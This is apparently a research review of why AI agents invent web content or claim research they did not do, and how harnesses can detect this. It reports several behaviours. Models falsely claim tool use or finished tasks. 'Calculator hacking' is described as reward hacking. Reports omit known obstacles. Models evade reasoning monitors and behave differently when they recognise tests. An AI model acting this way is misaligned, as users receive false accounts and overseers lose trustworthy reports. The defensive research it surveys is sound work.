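The argument is about guessing, but the records are about agents presenting guesses as what a source says. An agent that guesses when Mill Lane bridge will reopen may get the date wrong. If it attributes the guess to the council's notice, it misleads the reader about where the date came from, even if the date is right.

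### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test asks when a road will reopen, and the agent's fetch has timed out. Using what it knows about other roadworks, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of guessing the right day. The test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses would gain about 100 points and lose no points for making about 900 false statements.

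Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that grading which gives no credit for admitting ignorance is a main reason why models still invent things after training meant to stop it. Under such grading, any answer with some chance of being right scores more on average than an admission of ignorance, however unsure the model is. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scale might still place an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained inventions. Four of the ten used a language model as the grader, which sometimes accepts a wrong answer if it is plausible enough.

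Access to the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that the same grading rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer. This incentive applies to an agent that has received only a cookie banner.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

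*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | *t* = 50%, lose 1 point | *t* = 75%, lose 3 points | *t* = 90%, lose 9 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

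(The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to deduct points for wrong answers, as some school and university entrance exams have long done. They argue that a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh the many popular benchmarks that reward guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" separately explains why a model's guesses are so often wrong. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The dates in a small council's notice are a more extreme case, since the model has probably never seen them.

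### How much models guess

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's testing that the company published at its release, includes a pair of models that illustrate the argument well. Both answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | about 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | about 52% |
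| o3 | 54% | 46% | about 0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | about 5% |

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini slightly ahead of its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini made almost three times as many errors. If each error lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 on 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. The larger model changed much less, still attempting about 95% of the questions and getting two-fifths of them wrong.

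### Objections to the incentive argument

Kalai and colleagues show how a test-taker should behave to get the most points, but they don't train two copies of a model under different grading rules and compare the results. Benchmarks also differ from training rewards. A company may choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores, which would indirectly favour guessing, but its training could still penalise wrong answers. The SimpleQA results suggest that OpenAI did something like this when training its smaller model.

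Developers also often train models on people's preferences between answers, which may contribute more to the problem than benchmarks do. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this training favours invention because people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Penalising errors would help only if raters noticed them, and someone comparing two summaries of a page they haven't read seldom will. They are likely to prefer the complete summary to the one that reports a timeout.

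A penalty also depends on the model having some idea of how likely it is to be right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are fairly good at estimating their accuracy on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It also describes a mathematical result that no language model can be free of false output on every possible input. This result does little to excuse an invented web page, because the model can decline to answer, and when a failed fetch returns an error, that error is in the model's input.

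Kalai and colleagues' argument explains why models guess but not why they falsely claim to have done research, which is its biggest gap for web agents. Under the grading they criticise, "19 March" and "The council's notice gives 19 March" earn the same point. Training would favour the second answer only if something rewarded appearing to have looked it up. Human or automated graders could do this if they prefer answers with sources but don't check that the agent opened them.

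### Training a model to admit failure

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports that an earlier model, o3, sometimes falsely claimed to have taken actions or finished tasks. Earlier models also invented information when a tool, such as a web browser, was unreliable. OpenAI suggests that a model can learn this during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which high-scoring outputs become more likely. If the grader accepts a false claim, the model gets a high reward for it.

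To counter this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that it could not fully complete and rewarded it for admitting so. There were three kinds:

- Coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as no network access.
- Questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes.
- Requests with something essential missing, such as a question about an image that wasn't there.

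OpenAI then compared the model with o3. The first three rows show the share of responses classified as deceptive, so lower is better. The last row shows how often the model declined when it should have, so higher is better.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench, a public set of unanswerable or unclear questions | 44% | 53% |

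Of these developer tests, the one with broken browsing tools most closely resembles the Eastmere case. The 61% rate is surprisingly high, given that Sethi and colleagues found almost no dishonesty after clear errors. One likely reason is that Sethi and colleagues asked about fictional companies, which gave the model nothing to guess from. OpenAI had also chosen situations in which its earlier models behaved especially badly.

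The improvement may not extend far beyond those situations. The deception rate fell by 64 to 90% on the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of questions, gpt-5-thinking still failed to decline in almost half of the cases where it should have. The two models also differ in many ways besides this training, so OpenAI's comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

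Results from real use confirm some improvement. OpenAI used a monitor to check the written reasoning of both models in a large, representative set of ChatGPT conversations. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. This 56% fall is smaller than the 82% fall in the broken-browser test, but the monitor also covered many other kinds of deception. On a labelled set of conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. On ordinary traffic, where deception is rarer, a larger share of its flags could be false alarms.

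The newer model did worse in one category, more often omitting citations that its instructions required. OpenAI adds that in many of these cases there was nothing relevant to cite.

### A calculation presented as a search

GPT-5.1, the next model in the series, developed a new habit very close to claiming research it hadn't done. It used its browser tool as a calculator and then behaved as though it had searched the web. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. An agent asked about the Eastmere notice might use the browser tool to add two numbers, then give the closure dates as if it had found them in a search.

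An agent that does this can pass a simple check of its run log, because the log contains a successful call to the right tool, so an evaluator has to look at what the call did. Gurram's fabricated runs contained no executed tool call.

OpenAI's researchers classify the habit as reward hacking, meaning that the model earned reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Neither their paper nor the company's summary of it, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), specifies what the reward was for. It could have been for using the browser, since a calculation counts as use and takes less work than a search. Or a grader may have preferred answers that seemed researched. OpenAI's other name for the habit, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", suggests that the model may have used calculations to avoid a requirement to cite web pages,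 since a calculation returns none.

Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour that OpenAI found in any of the releases it analysed. To see whether a later model, GPT-5.4, would do the same, the company simulated its release:

1. It sampled real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model and removed the last reply from each.
2. GPT-5.4 wrote a new reply.
3. A grading model read the reply and the reasoning behind it, and labelled any misconduct.
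4. After the release, the same grader labelled real GPT-5.4 conversations, so that OpenAI could compare the forecast with the outcome.

The table shows four of the twenty behaviours that the researchers tracked, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating tool outputs or inventing tool-backed results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
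| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished a task it hasn't finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for any behaviour. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product, and suspect that the most important was their use of a different system to generate the replies. A model may therefore use a tool properly in a test and misuse it in a product. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), OpenAI had judged from an earlier round of simulation that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely. Once the model was in use, calculator hacking and false claims about tools both roughly tripled from their GPT-5.2 levels.

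These behaviours are still rare. About one GPT-5.4 reply in 2,800 involved calculator hacking, and one in 480 contained a false claim about tools. But the totals include replies for which the model needed no tool, so the rate among replies that relied on a web page could be much higher. OpenAI also left out conversations with attached files, business accounts and its coding agent, so the rates don't cover missing attachments or most of the long tasks in which an agent has many chances to misreport its work.

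The increases are probably too large to be chance. In the researchers' samples, the calculator figures correspond to roughly 22 replies by GPT-5.2 and almost 250 by GPT-5.4. The cause is less clear, because rates also varied from week to week for the same model, and OpenAI changed its instructions to the models during those periods.

### Obstacles left out of a report

An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three council notices and one of them won't load. If the agent summarises the other two without mentioning the third, every sentence may be faithful, but the user will think the summary covers all three.

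OpenAI found in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, the model they replaced, on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* adds that the problem appeared in two tests. In one example, the file the model was supposed to edit was missing. Extra instructions in Codex reduced the omissions.

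Training models to admit failure evidently hasn't solved the problem permanently, although the GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 results come from different tests and can't be compared directly. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

One possible cause is a preference for short, polished work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the models as needing fewer tokens, and Astra's professional writing as having less filler. A grader who rewards clean, brief reports could teach a model to cut not only filler but also the admission that a file was missing. Nothing OpenAI has published confirms this, but it would explain how omissions could increase without any reward for dishonesty.

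### Deception, guessing or error

OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. That definition doesn't require an intention to mislead. An agent that mistakes a menu for the Eastmere notice and reports having read the notice has also misrepresented its actions. A deception rate of 11% may therefore include mistakes and guesses as well as lies.

Three kinds of evidence can help separate them: the model's written reasoning, what it does when a failure is obvious, and how its behaviour changes with the reward.

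| | Written reasoning | When the failure is obvious | When training rewards admissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error | Treats the menu as the notice | Reports it | Little change, unless the model learns to check |
| Guess | Notes that the date is missing and estimates it | May still guess | Fewer guesses |
| Deception | Notes that the fetch failed and plans to hide it | Still claims success | Fewer false claims, or better-hidden ones |

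Many of the failures in the earlier experiments are best explained as mistakes rather than deception. Agents that invented content when given faulty data mostly reported the problem when they got a clear error, which is hard to explain if they were trying to deceive. Kaynar and colleagues' agents also fabricated more when they couldn't write out their reasoning, as expected if they failed to notice the fault. The harness for Gurram's agents accepted an answer before the tool had run, so their behaviour is also poor evidence of deception.

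Error can't explain every case. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the failure was plainly visible, yet models still claimed success when a user demanded a definite answer or asked them to hide the problem. In some cases the models were obeying a bad request, but their claims were still false. Error also isn't a natural explanation for GPT-6.2's omissions, since OpenAI describes the obstacles as known. Guessing doesn't fit them either, because the model left information out and added none.

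A model's written reasoning provides the most direct evidence of deception. The third row in the table of GPT-5.4's behaviour counts replies in which the model presented something as true although its reasoning indicated that it wasn't. There were 322 of these per 100,000, or about one in 310. If the grader labelled them correctly, the model wasn't simply mistaken or guessing. The count includes false statements of every kind, though, and Williams and colleagues don't report how many concerned web pages.

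Reasoning that shows no sign of misreporting is becoming weaker evidence that a model's report is honest. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and thezvi quotes a finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading such monitoring in some tests. A model can also misreport its work without mentioning this in its reasoning.

Tests can also miss invented research because a model may recognise that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own runs, it classed at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. A model that recognises a broken browser as part of a test may report the failure there but conceal a similar one in real use.

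The evidence on rewards suggests that training plays a role, but it doesn't show whether models are deceiving or guessing, since a reward can encourage either. GPT-5's lower rates after OpenAI rewarded admissions are consistent with this, as is the calculator habit. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases how often models exploit loopholes in a task. These rates also varied between developers' models, with Grok 4 highest and Claude models lowest. An agent rewarded for finished reports has a similar reason to skip the reading, although exploiting a loophole is not the same as lying about it.

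## Which instructions and tool designs reduce invention?

Developers who build on a commercial model can't change its training, but they can change the harness, the fetch tool and the instructions. Simple instructions produced some of the largest measured improvements. When Sethi and colleagues told a model to state, before answering, whether its tool had returned anything usable, dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Every tool result in that test was unusable, so it can't show whether the instruction also makes a model reject good pages.

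### Making sure the fetch happens

Many model interfaces let a developer force a tool call. Anthropic's *Define tools* lists four settings: Claude decides whether to call a tool (the default), must call some tool, must call one named tool, or can't call any. To force a call, Anthropic's software writes the start of Claude's reply, so Claude can't begin with prose. OpenAI's *New API feature* announces a similar setting, "required", which forces a call but lets the model choose among the available functions.

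For the Eastmere notice, the harness would require the agent to call the fetch tool only on the first turn. If the requirement stayed in place, the agent would have to keep fetching and could not write the summary.

Several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, return an error if a tool call is forced, though Haiku 5.5 accepts forced calls (Albert, 2024, *Tool choice*, a tutorial that Anthropic has since updated). One recommended substitute is to name the tool in the prompt, which makes a call more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The models in Soni's tests skipped calls even though the finance prompt clearly required them.

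If the user's message contains an address, the harness can run the fetch tool and add the result to the conversation before the model writes anything, so the model can't skip the call. This doesn't work for a research agent, which has to decide which pages to open.

If the model writes its tool calls as plain text, the harness also needs to stop the output after each call. Gurram suggests either a stop sequence or a rule that rejects a final answer when the call before it never ran. He expects these changes to remove much of the fabrication in his study, but he tested neither. He did test a prompt that specified the inputs each tool accepts, which his original prompt had left out. With this change, GPT-4o-mini's share of correct answers rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

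A rule that rejects answers is also useful with native tool calling. Before passing on a summary, the harness checks the run log for a completed fetch of the requested page. If there isn't one, it returns the summary to the model and asks it to make the call. The harness should limit the number of rejections, or a model that keeps answering without making the call could keep it in a loop.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it cannot prevent |
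| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced call | An answer without any tool call | A call with the wrong address, a failed fetch, or a summary that ignores the page |
| Stop sequence | An answer written before the tool has run | An answer from a model that never requests the tool |
| Rejecting answers with no fetch in the log | Delivery of a summary when no fetch took place | Invention after a fetch that failed or returned the wrong content |

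If a looser rule accepted any tool call, a model could easily satisfy it without reading anything. For example, GPT-5.1 tends to use its browser as a calculator, and those calls would satisfy the rule.

Fetching the wrong page can lead to many wrong answers, because agents seldom notice the mistake. Gurram altered an input to the first call in some runs and compared them with normal runs of the same tasks. In the 376 pairs where the altered call ran cleanly, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. When a correct answer became a wrong one, the agent usually hadn't repeated the call with the right value. Gurram introduced these errors himself, so the results don't show how often agents ask for the wrong page.

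Anthropic's "strict" option checks that a tool's inputs have the right format, but a well-formed address for the wrong page would pass. Gurram suggests comparing the inputs with the user's request. This is easy for a page summary, since the harness only has to check that the address matches the one the user gave.

None of these measures helps once a tool returns an unusable result. Sethi and colleagues' harness forced a tool call in every trial, and 14.1% of the responses were still dishonest.

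### Turning silent failures into errors

Under their main prompt, Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest responses when the tool clearly reported an error. They therefore propose turning unsignalled failures into clear error messages before the result reaches the model, but leave testing this to future work.

In this fictional example, the council's site has returned a cookie banner instead of the Eastmere notice:

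| Field | Ordinary result | Converted result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status | ok | failed: cookie banner, no page content |
| Requested address | | /news/mill-lane-bridge |
| Final address | | /cookie-settings |
| Length | | 65 characters |
| Truncated | | no |
| Text | "We value your privacy. Accept all cookies or manage your choices." | Withheld |

The final address shows whether the site redirected the request, for example from a missing page to its homepage. The length gives the model a second reason to doubt the result. If the tool had cut off the notice after two sentences, the status would be "partial", and the other fields would give the full page's length and the point at which to resume.

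The tool first has to detect the failure. Simple rules can catch many cases, such as a changed address or a request to prove that the visitor is human. Shells are harder to detect, so the tool could open suspiciously short pages in a browser. Doing this recovered the main content of most shells in Zhang's data.

If the rules for withholding a page's text are too strict, the tool will reject good pages. A council might publish a notice that reads, in full, "Mill Lane bridge is closed until further notice." If the tool withheld it for being too short, it would cause the agent to report a failure that hadn't happened. When the check is inconclusive, the tool should pass on the text with a warning.

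In the closest test of this idea, by Kaynar and colleagues, agents fabricated less than half as often when the tool reported that data was unavailable as when it returned misleading partial data. The message also raised the share of correct answers from 42.0% to 60.5%, presumably because it prompted agents to look elsewhere. An agent may therefore do better with no data than with misleading partial data, at least when it can find the answer another way, as it could in these tasks.

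A small council notice may exist on only one page, so part of it is better than nothing if the agent treats it as incomplete. But Kaynar and colleagues removed the partial data and did not test labelling it as incomplete. In the bug report about the truncated GitHub page, the model ignored separate fields showing that text was missing. A warning at the point where the text cuts off would probably be harder to miss.

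*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of agent tools called ToolUniverse, similarly recommends alerting the agent or user whenever a call reaches a known limit of the tool. It also argues that developers should test the whole chain from agent to tool, because a failure may come from the connections between the parts. Picoclaw's fetch tool, for instance, downloaded pages correctly but failed to pass on their text. A check at the download stage would have found nothing wrong, so the last check should examine exactly what the model will receive.

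An error message is more useful if the agent can do something about it. In another of Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, agents came across files they didn't have permission to open. When the researchers let the agents change the permissions, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. A browser tool could similarly help a web agent read pages that need scripts, if the model is capable enough to use it.

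### Giving the model a way to report failure

Zhu and colleagues found that models often claimed success after a visible failure when the user insisted on a definite answer, so a clear error doesn't guarantee an honest answer. The prompt can make honesty easier by telling the model what to do when it has nothing to report.

Sethi and colleagues required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before every answer. The model must choose FAILED if the tool returned nothing usable for the question. The instruction's examples of unusable results include errors, empty results, redacted values and unreadable text.

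They compared this with two weaker instructions on the same 688 questions. Both told the model to check the tool's result, but neither gave it an alternative to answering.

| Prompt | Dishonest responses | Questions improved | Questions made worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, which tells the model to rely on the tool's value | 14.10% | | |
| Original plus the status line | 0.87% | 92 | 1 |
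| Instruction to check, replacing the instruction to rely on the value | 4.51% | 73 | 7 |
| Original plus an instruction to check | 6.54% | 67 | 15 |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named failure state, an explicit alternative to answering. The results fit this explanation, but the list of examples may also have helped, because it closely matches the failures in the benchmark.

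The same wording also lowered the dishonest rate when used in the prompts of three popular toolkits, though by less. The rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% for CrewAI, from 13.4% to 3.6% for LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% for smolagents. These are reductions of about 50 to 80%, compared with 94% for the researchers' own prompt. The CrewAI figures cover only the eight subject areas that the researchers had not used to choose the instruction.

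A harness can read the status line automatically and, for example, retry the fetch. It should treat a missing line as a warning, because 46 to 49% of the responses without one were fabrications.

Over 99.6% of the responses marked FAILED were honest reports, but FAILED was the right label for every question in the test. A model that wrote FAILED without looking at the result would have scored just as well, so the figure doesn't measure how often the instruction would make an agent reject a page that had arrived intact.

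Kaynar and colleagues tried a plainer instruction, which told agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value that no tool had returned. It reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and most of the reduction came after visible errors. When the system denied permission to open a file, for example, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. The instruction didn't help when the tool returned partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that adds up half the rows of a table gets no signal that its total is invented.

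The status line would probably have the same weakness. It worked on many unsignalled failures in Sethi's benchmark, but the tool results in those cases usually lacked a readable version of the value the user wanted. If a fetch tool silently cut off the Eastmere notice after the two dates, an agent asked for a summary could easily write "OK" without noticing the cut. For web pages, the instruction therefore needs to be paired with a tool that reports truncation.

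### A four-part report

Zhu and colleagues tested two prompts on tasks in which the model could always see that the tool had failed. The first, a "transparency instruction", prohibited unsupported claims and asked for the limitation and a useful next step. The second, an "evidence contract", required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. After a timeout on the Eastmere page, an agent following it might write:

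- **Status:** I could not summarise the notice.
- **Evidence:** The fetch tool reported that the council's server timed out.
- **Limitation:** I have not seen the notice, so I can't confirm any dates.
- **Next action:** I can try again, or you can paste the text here.

The table shows the results for six models, with 1,200 responses to each prompt:

| Outcome | Ordinary prompt | Transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
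| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Fabricated detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The transparency instruction worked very well for some models and poorly for others. False successes fell from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. With the evidence contract, no model had a false success rate above 2%.

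The contract changed both the wording and the layout of the answer, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Although the researchers hid which prompt produced each response, the scorers could still recognise the four fields. But the improvement was large and appeared in all six models, so it is unlikely to be just an effect of the scoring.

The output format must let the agent report a failure. For example, a program that accepts only a reopening date needs an optional "could not determine" field.

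A model can also fill in an evidence field without having any evidence. In Soni's tests, one small model named tools it had never successfully called. The harness has a record of which calls ran, so it can fill in the status and address and leave only the explanation to the model.

### The cost when the page is intact

Neither Sethi's nor Zhu's benchmark included successful tool calls. In Kaynar's, agents could succeed, and the honesty instruction barely changed the share of correct answers (45.6% without it, 44.9% with it).

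Similar instructions can have larger drawbacks when the text is very long. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) inserted invented facts into novels by Balzac and asked four models about them. One prompt asked for the most logical answer or a reasonable inference. The other added strict instructions, such as to admit when the answer wasn't in the text. The faithfulness score measures how well a model avoided making things up, and 100% means it made nothing up.

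| Model | Stated facts found, ordinary prompt | Stated facts found, strict prompt | Faithfulness, ordinary prompt | Faithfulness, strict prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 90.3% | 74.1% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 86.7% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% | 98.0% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 78.8% | 83.2% | 82.4% |

The strict prompt had both the largest benefit and the largest downside for ChatGPT-5-mini, but made little difference either way for Gemini and Claude. A developer therefore can't assume that an instruction that works for one model will suit another.

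The strict prompt lowered the share of facts found the most, from 89% to 72%, when the text filled ChatGPT-5-mini's context window of 272,000 tokens. The most systematic failures appeared once the text exceeded 60% of the window, or about 163,000 tokens. A summary of a single page of ordinary length should therefore be safe. A research agent that kept 100 average pages in its context would have about 250,000 tokens and could start to report that facts were missing when they were in the text.

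### Keeping the writer close to the source

Better failure reports don't prevent mistakes in summaries of pages that the agent fetched successfully. Hirsch and colleagues tried two ways to reduce such mistakes in AI-Q, a research agent. Its interim notes contained many errors, but its excerpts from single pages were mostly sound.

The first change removed the researcher's notes and gave the orchestrator only the excerpts, which AI-Q already attached to the end of each note. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt forbidding it to use information without citations. This sentence came directly after an existing instruction to fall back on "best-effort" analysis when a search returned too little, and that earlier instruction may itself have encouraged invention.

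*Who is the Agent to Blame?* reports the results for 50 questions, with standard errors:

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 |
| No uncited information | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 |

Report quality hardly changed, with all three versions scoring between 52.4 and 52.6. The gains in recall are about five points, but each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so chance could explain much of the difference. A question-by-question comparison of the versions would be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one. The gain in precision from using excerpts is somewhat more convincing. Hirsch and colleagues tested each change separately, so it isn't clear whether the two together would do better.

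Higher recall doesn't necessarily mean less invention, because adding a missing citation also raises it. After the second change, the share of the orchestrator's errors that concerned citations fell from 70% to 60%, so the share that were inventions rose from 30% to 40%. Combining these shares with the recall figures gives a rough estimate of how many of the report's sentences contained something that the orchestrator had invented:

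Before: 35.5% × 0.847 × 0.30 ≈ 9%

After: 30.4% × 0.770 × 0.40 ≈ 9%

The first number in each line is the share of sentences without adequate support, and the second is the share of errors traced to the orchestrator. By this estimate, the instruction improved the citations but did not reduce the orchestrator's inventions. Hirsch and colleagues did not publish the same breakdown for the first change.

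### Quoting before summarising

A single agent can also stay close to its source by copying out the relevant passages before it writes the summary. For the Eastmere notice, it would first copy the sentence stating that Mill Lane bridge will close "to motor vehicles". It should then be less likely to drop those words, because they would be recent in its context when it wrote about the closure. A model that adds quotations after writing may instead just look for support for what it has already written, as Khan and Bhuyan's model did with the Joker.

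*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) uses prompts that make a model reuse the source's wording in its answer. In one version, a "writer" drafts the answer and a "reviewer" suggests changes, asking for more copying if too little of the draft comes directly from the source. This makes careless paraphrase less likely, but a summary made of copied phrases can be awkward to read.

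*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked 14 models to support clinical claims with exact quotations. When the researchers changed the prompt to ask for a passage that supported every point in the claim, rather than a short passage, the share of fully supported claims rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points and the quotations became 27% longer. The models differed greatly in how well they followed the new prompt. GPT-5-mini scored 94.7% for exact quotation and GPT-4.1-mini scored 21.1%, so a developer shouldn't assume that text in quotation marks comes from the page.

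*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) answers questions about research papers with passages taken from the papers. This avoids paraphrase errors, but a passage can still mislead when read out of context, as a few excerpts in Hirsch and colleagues' data did.

These studies make quoting first reasonable to try, but they don't compare summaries written after quoting with summaries written straight from the page. Quoting first also works best when the fetch tool returns the page's own text. If a second model has already condensed the notice and changed £86,000 to £68,000, the main agent will quote the wrong figure.

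## Can software check that each statement came from a fetched page?

If the harness has kept the page, a program can easily check a quotation by searching for its words. The same program can look for each figure and confirm that the agent fetched the page it cites. These checks are fast, take little compute, and catch some invented content that readers miss, but a false sentence can pass all of them.

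### A false sentence that passes every check

Suppose an agent has fetched the whole Eastmere notice and writes this sentence, with a link to the notice: Mill Lane bridge will close "to motor vehicles" on 19 March.

| Check | What the program looks for | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Address | A completed fetch of the linked page in the run log | Pass |
| Number | "19 March" in the page's text | Pass |
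| Quotation | "to motor vehicles", word for word, in the page's text | Pass |

According to the notice, the bridge closes on 8 March and reopens on 19 March. Every part of the summary's sentence is on the page, but the agent has given the reopening date as the closing date. A driver who trusted the summary would find the road shut eleven days earlier than expected.

It helps to separate three questions, because code can settle some of them and not others:

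1. Did the harness fetch the page? Code can settle this from the run log, as long as the harness made the call itself and nobody has altered the log.
2. Does the text occur in the page? Code can settle this for exact quotations. It can also do so for figures and dates if it recognises different ways of writing them, such as "8 March" and "2026-03-08". It can't do so for a paraphrase, which uses different words.
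3. Does the text support the statement? Code can settle this only in narrow cases, such as a total that it can recalculate. Otherwise a person or a language model has to read the passage.

### Signed receipts

A run log is good evidence of a fetch only if the model can't add entries to it. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system, NabaOS, in which the harness signs a receipt for every tool call. For the Eastmere notice it would work like this:

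1. The model requests the notice, and the harness runs the fetch.
2. The harness writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, some facts taken from the result, and a hash of both the request and the result. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one character of the text gives a different code.
3. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it can't forge a receipt.
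4. The model gets the result and the receipt's ID. In its answer, it labels each claim with that ID and with the kind of claim it is, such as a direct report, an inference, or a statement that the tool found nothing.
5. A program looks up each receipt, checks the signature, and compares the claim with the recorded facts.

If the agent had never fetched the notice, it would have no valid receipt to cite. If it had changed the cost to £68,000, the figure would not match the receipt.

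Basu tested the system on 1,200 responses with an inserted error and 600 without one. There were 200 responses for each type of error:

| Inserted error | Detected |
| --- | --- |
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| An altered fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct report | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

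The system also raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean responses. Basu gives the overall detection rate as 91%, but the six rates average 87%. Almost 6% of the invented tool calls went undetected, which is odd because looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail. Basu doesn't explain either point.

The main limit is that Basu inserted the errors into correct answers based on simulated tools. A typical change turned "3 emails" into "5 emails", which is easy to catch when the receipt records the number of emails. Real summaries often go wrong less obviously, for example by dropping "to motor vehicles". Basu acknowledges that receipts can miss a subtly misleading paraphrase.

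Web pages are also harder to turn into a list of facts than the output of an email tool, which has labelled fields, so the harness can copy the sender and the count. A council notice is prose, so something has to select which details to record. If a language model does this, it can make the same kinds of mistake as the summariser.

A valid receipt doesn't show that the right content arrived either. If the council's site returns a cookie banner, the harness will sign a receipt for the banner. If the fetch tool uses a second model, the receipt may cover only that model's answer, so the harness needs to store the page's text as well.

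The only results from live runs suggest that false alarms could be more common than Basu's 4%. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a later receipt system that keeps the signing key in a separate program, where compromised agent code can't reach it. Its receipts show whether a call succeeded, failed, or was rejected by the tool before running. The system checks claims about actions, such as "I've sent the email", not claims about a page's content. Its verdicts were right on 93.2% of 250 stored examples, but on only 76.7% of 60 live runs. In the live runs, it caught 25 of the 26 answers with unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones.

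### Checking and replacing links

Receipts are available only when the harness controls the tools. When it doesn't, as with a commercial research agent, Basu proposes fetching every cited address again. This method produced the 78.4% in the table, which is the lowest of the six rates because sites block or limit automated requests and pages change. A second fetch also can't show whether the agent ever opened the page.

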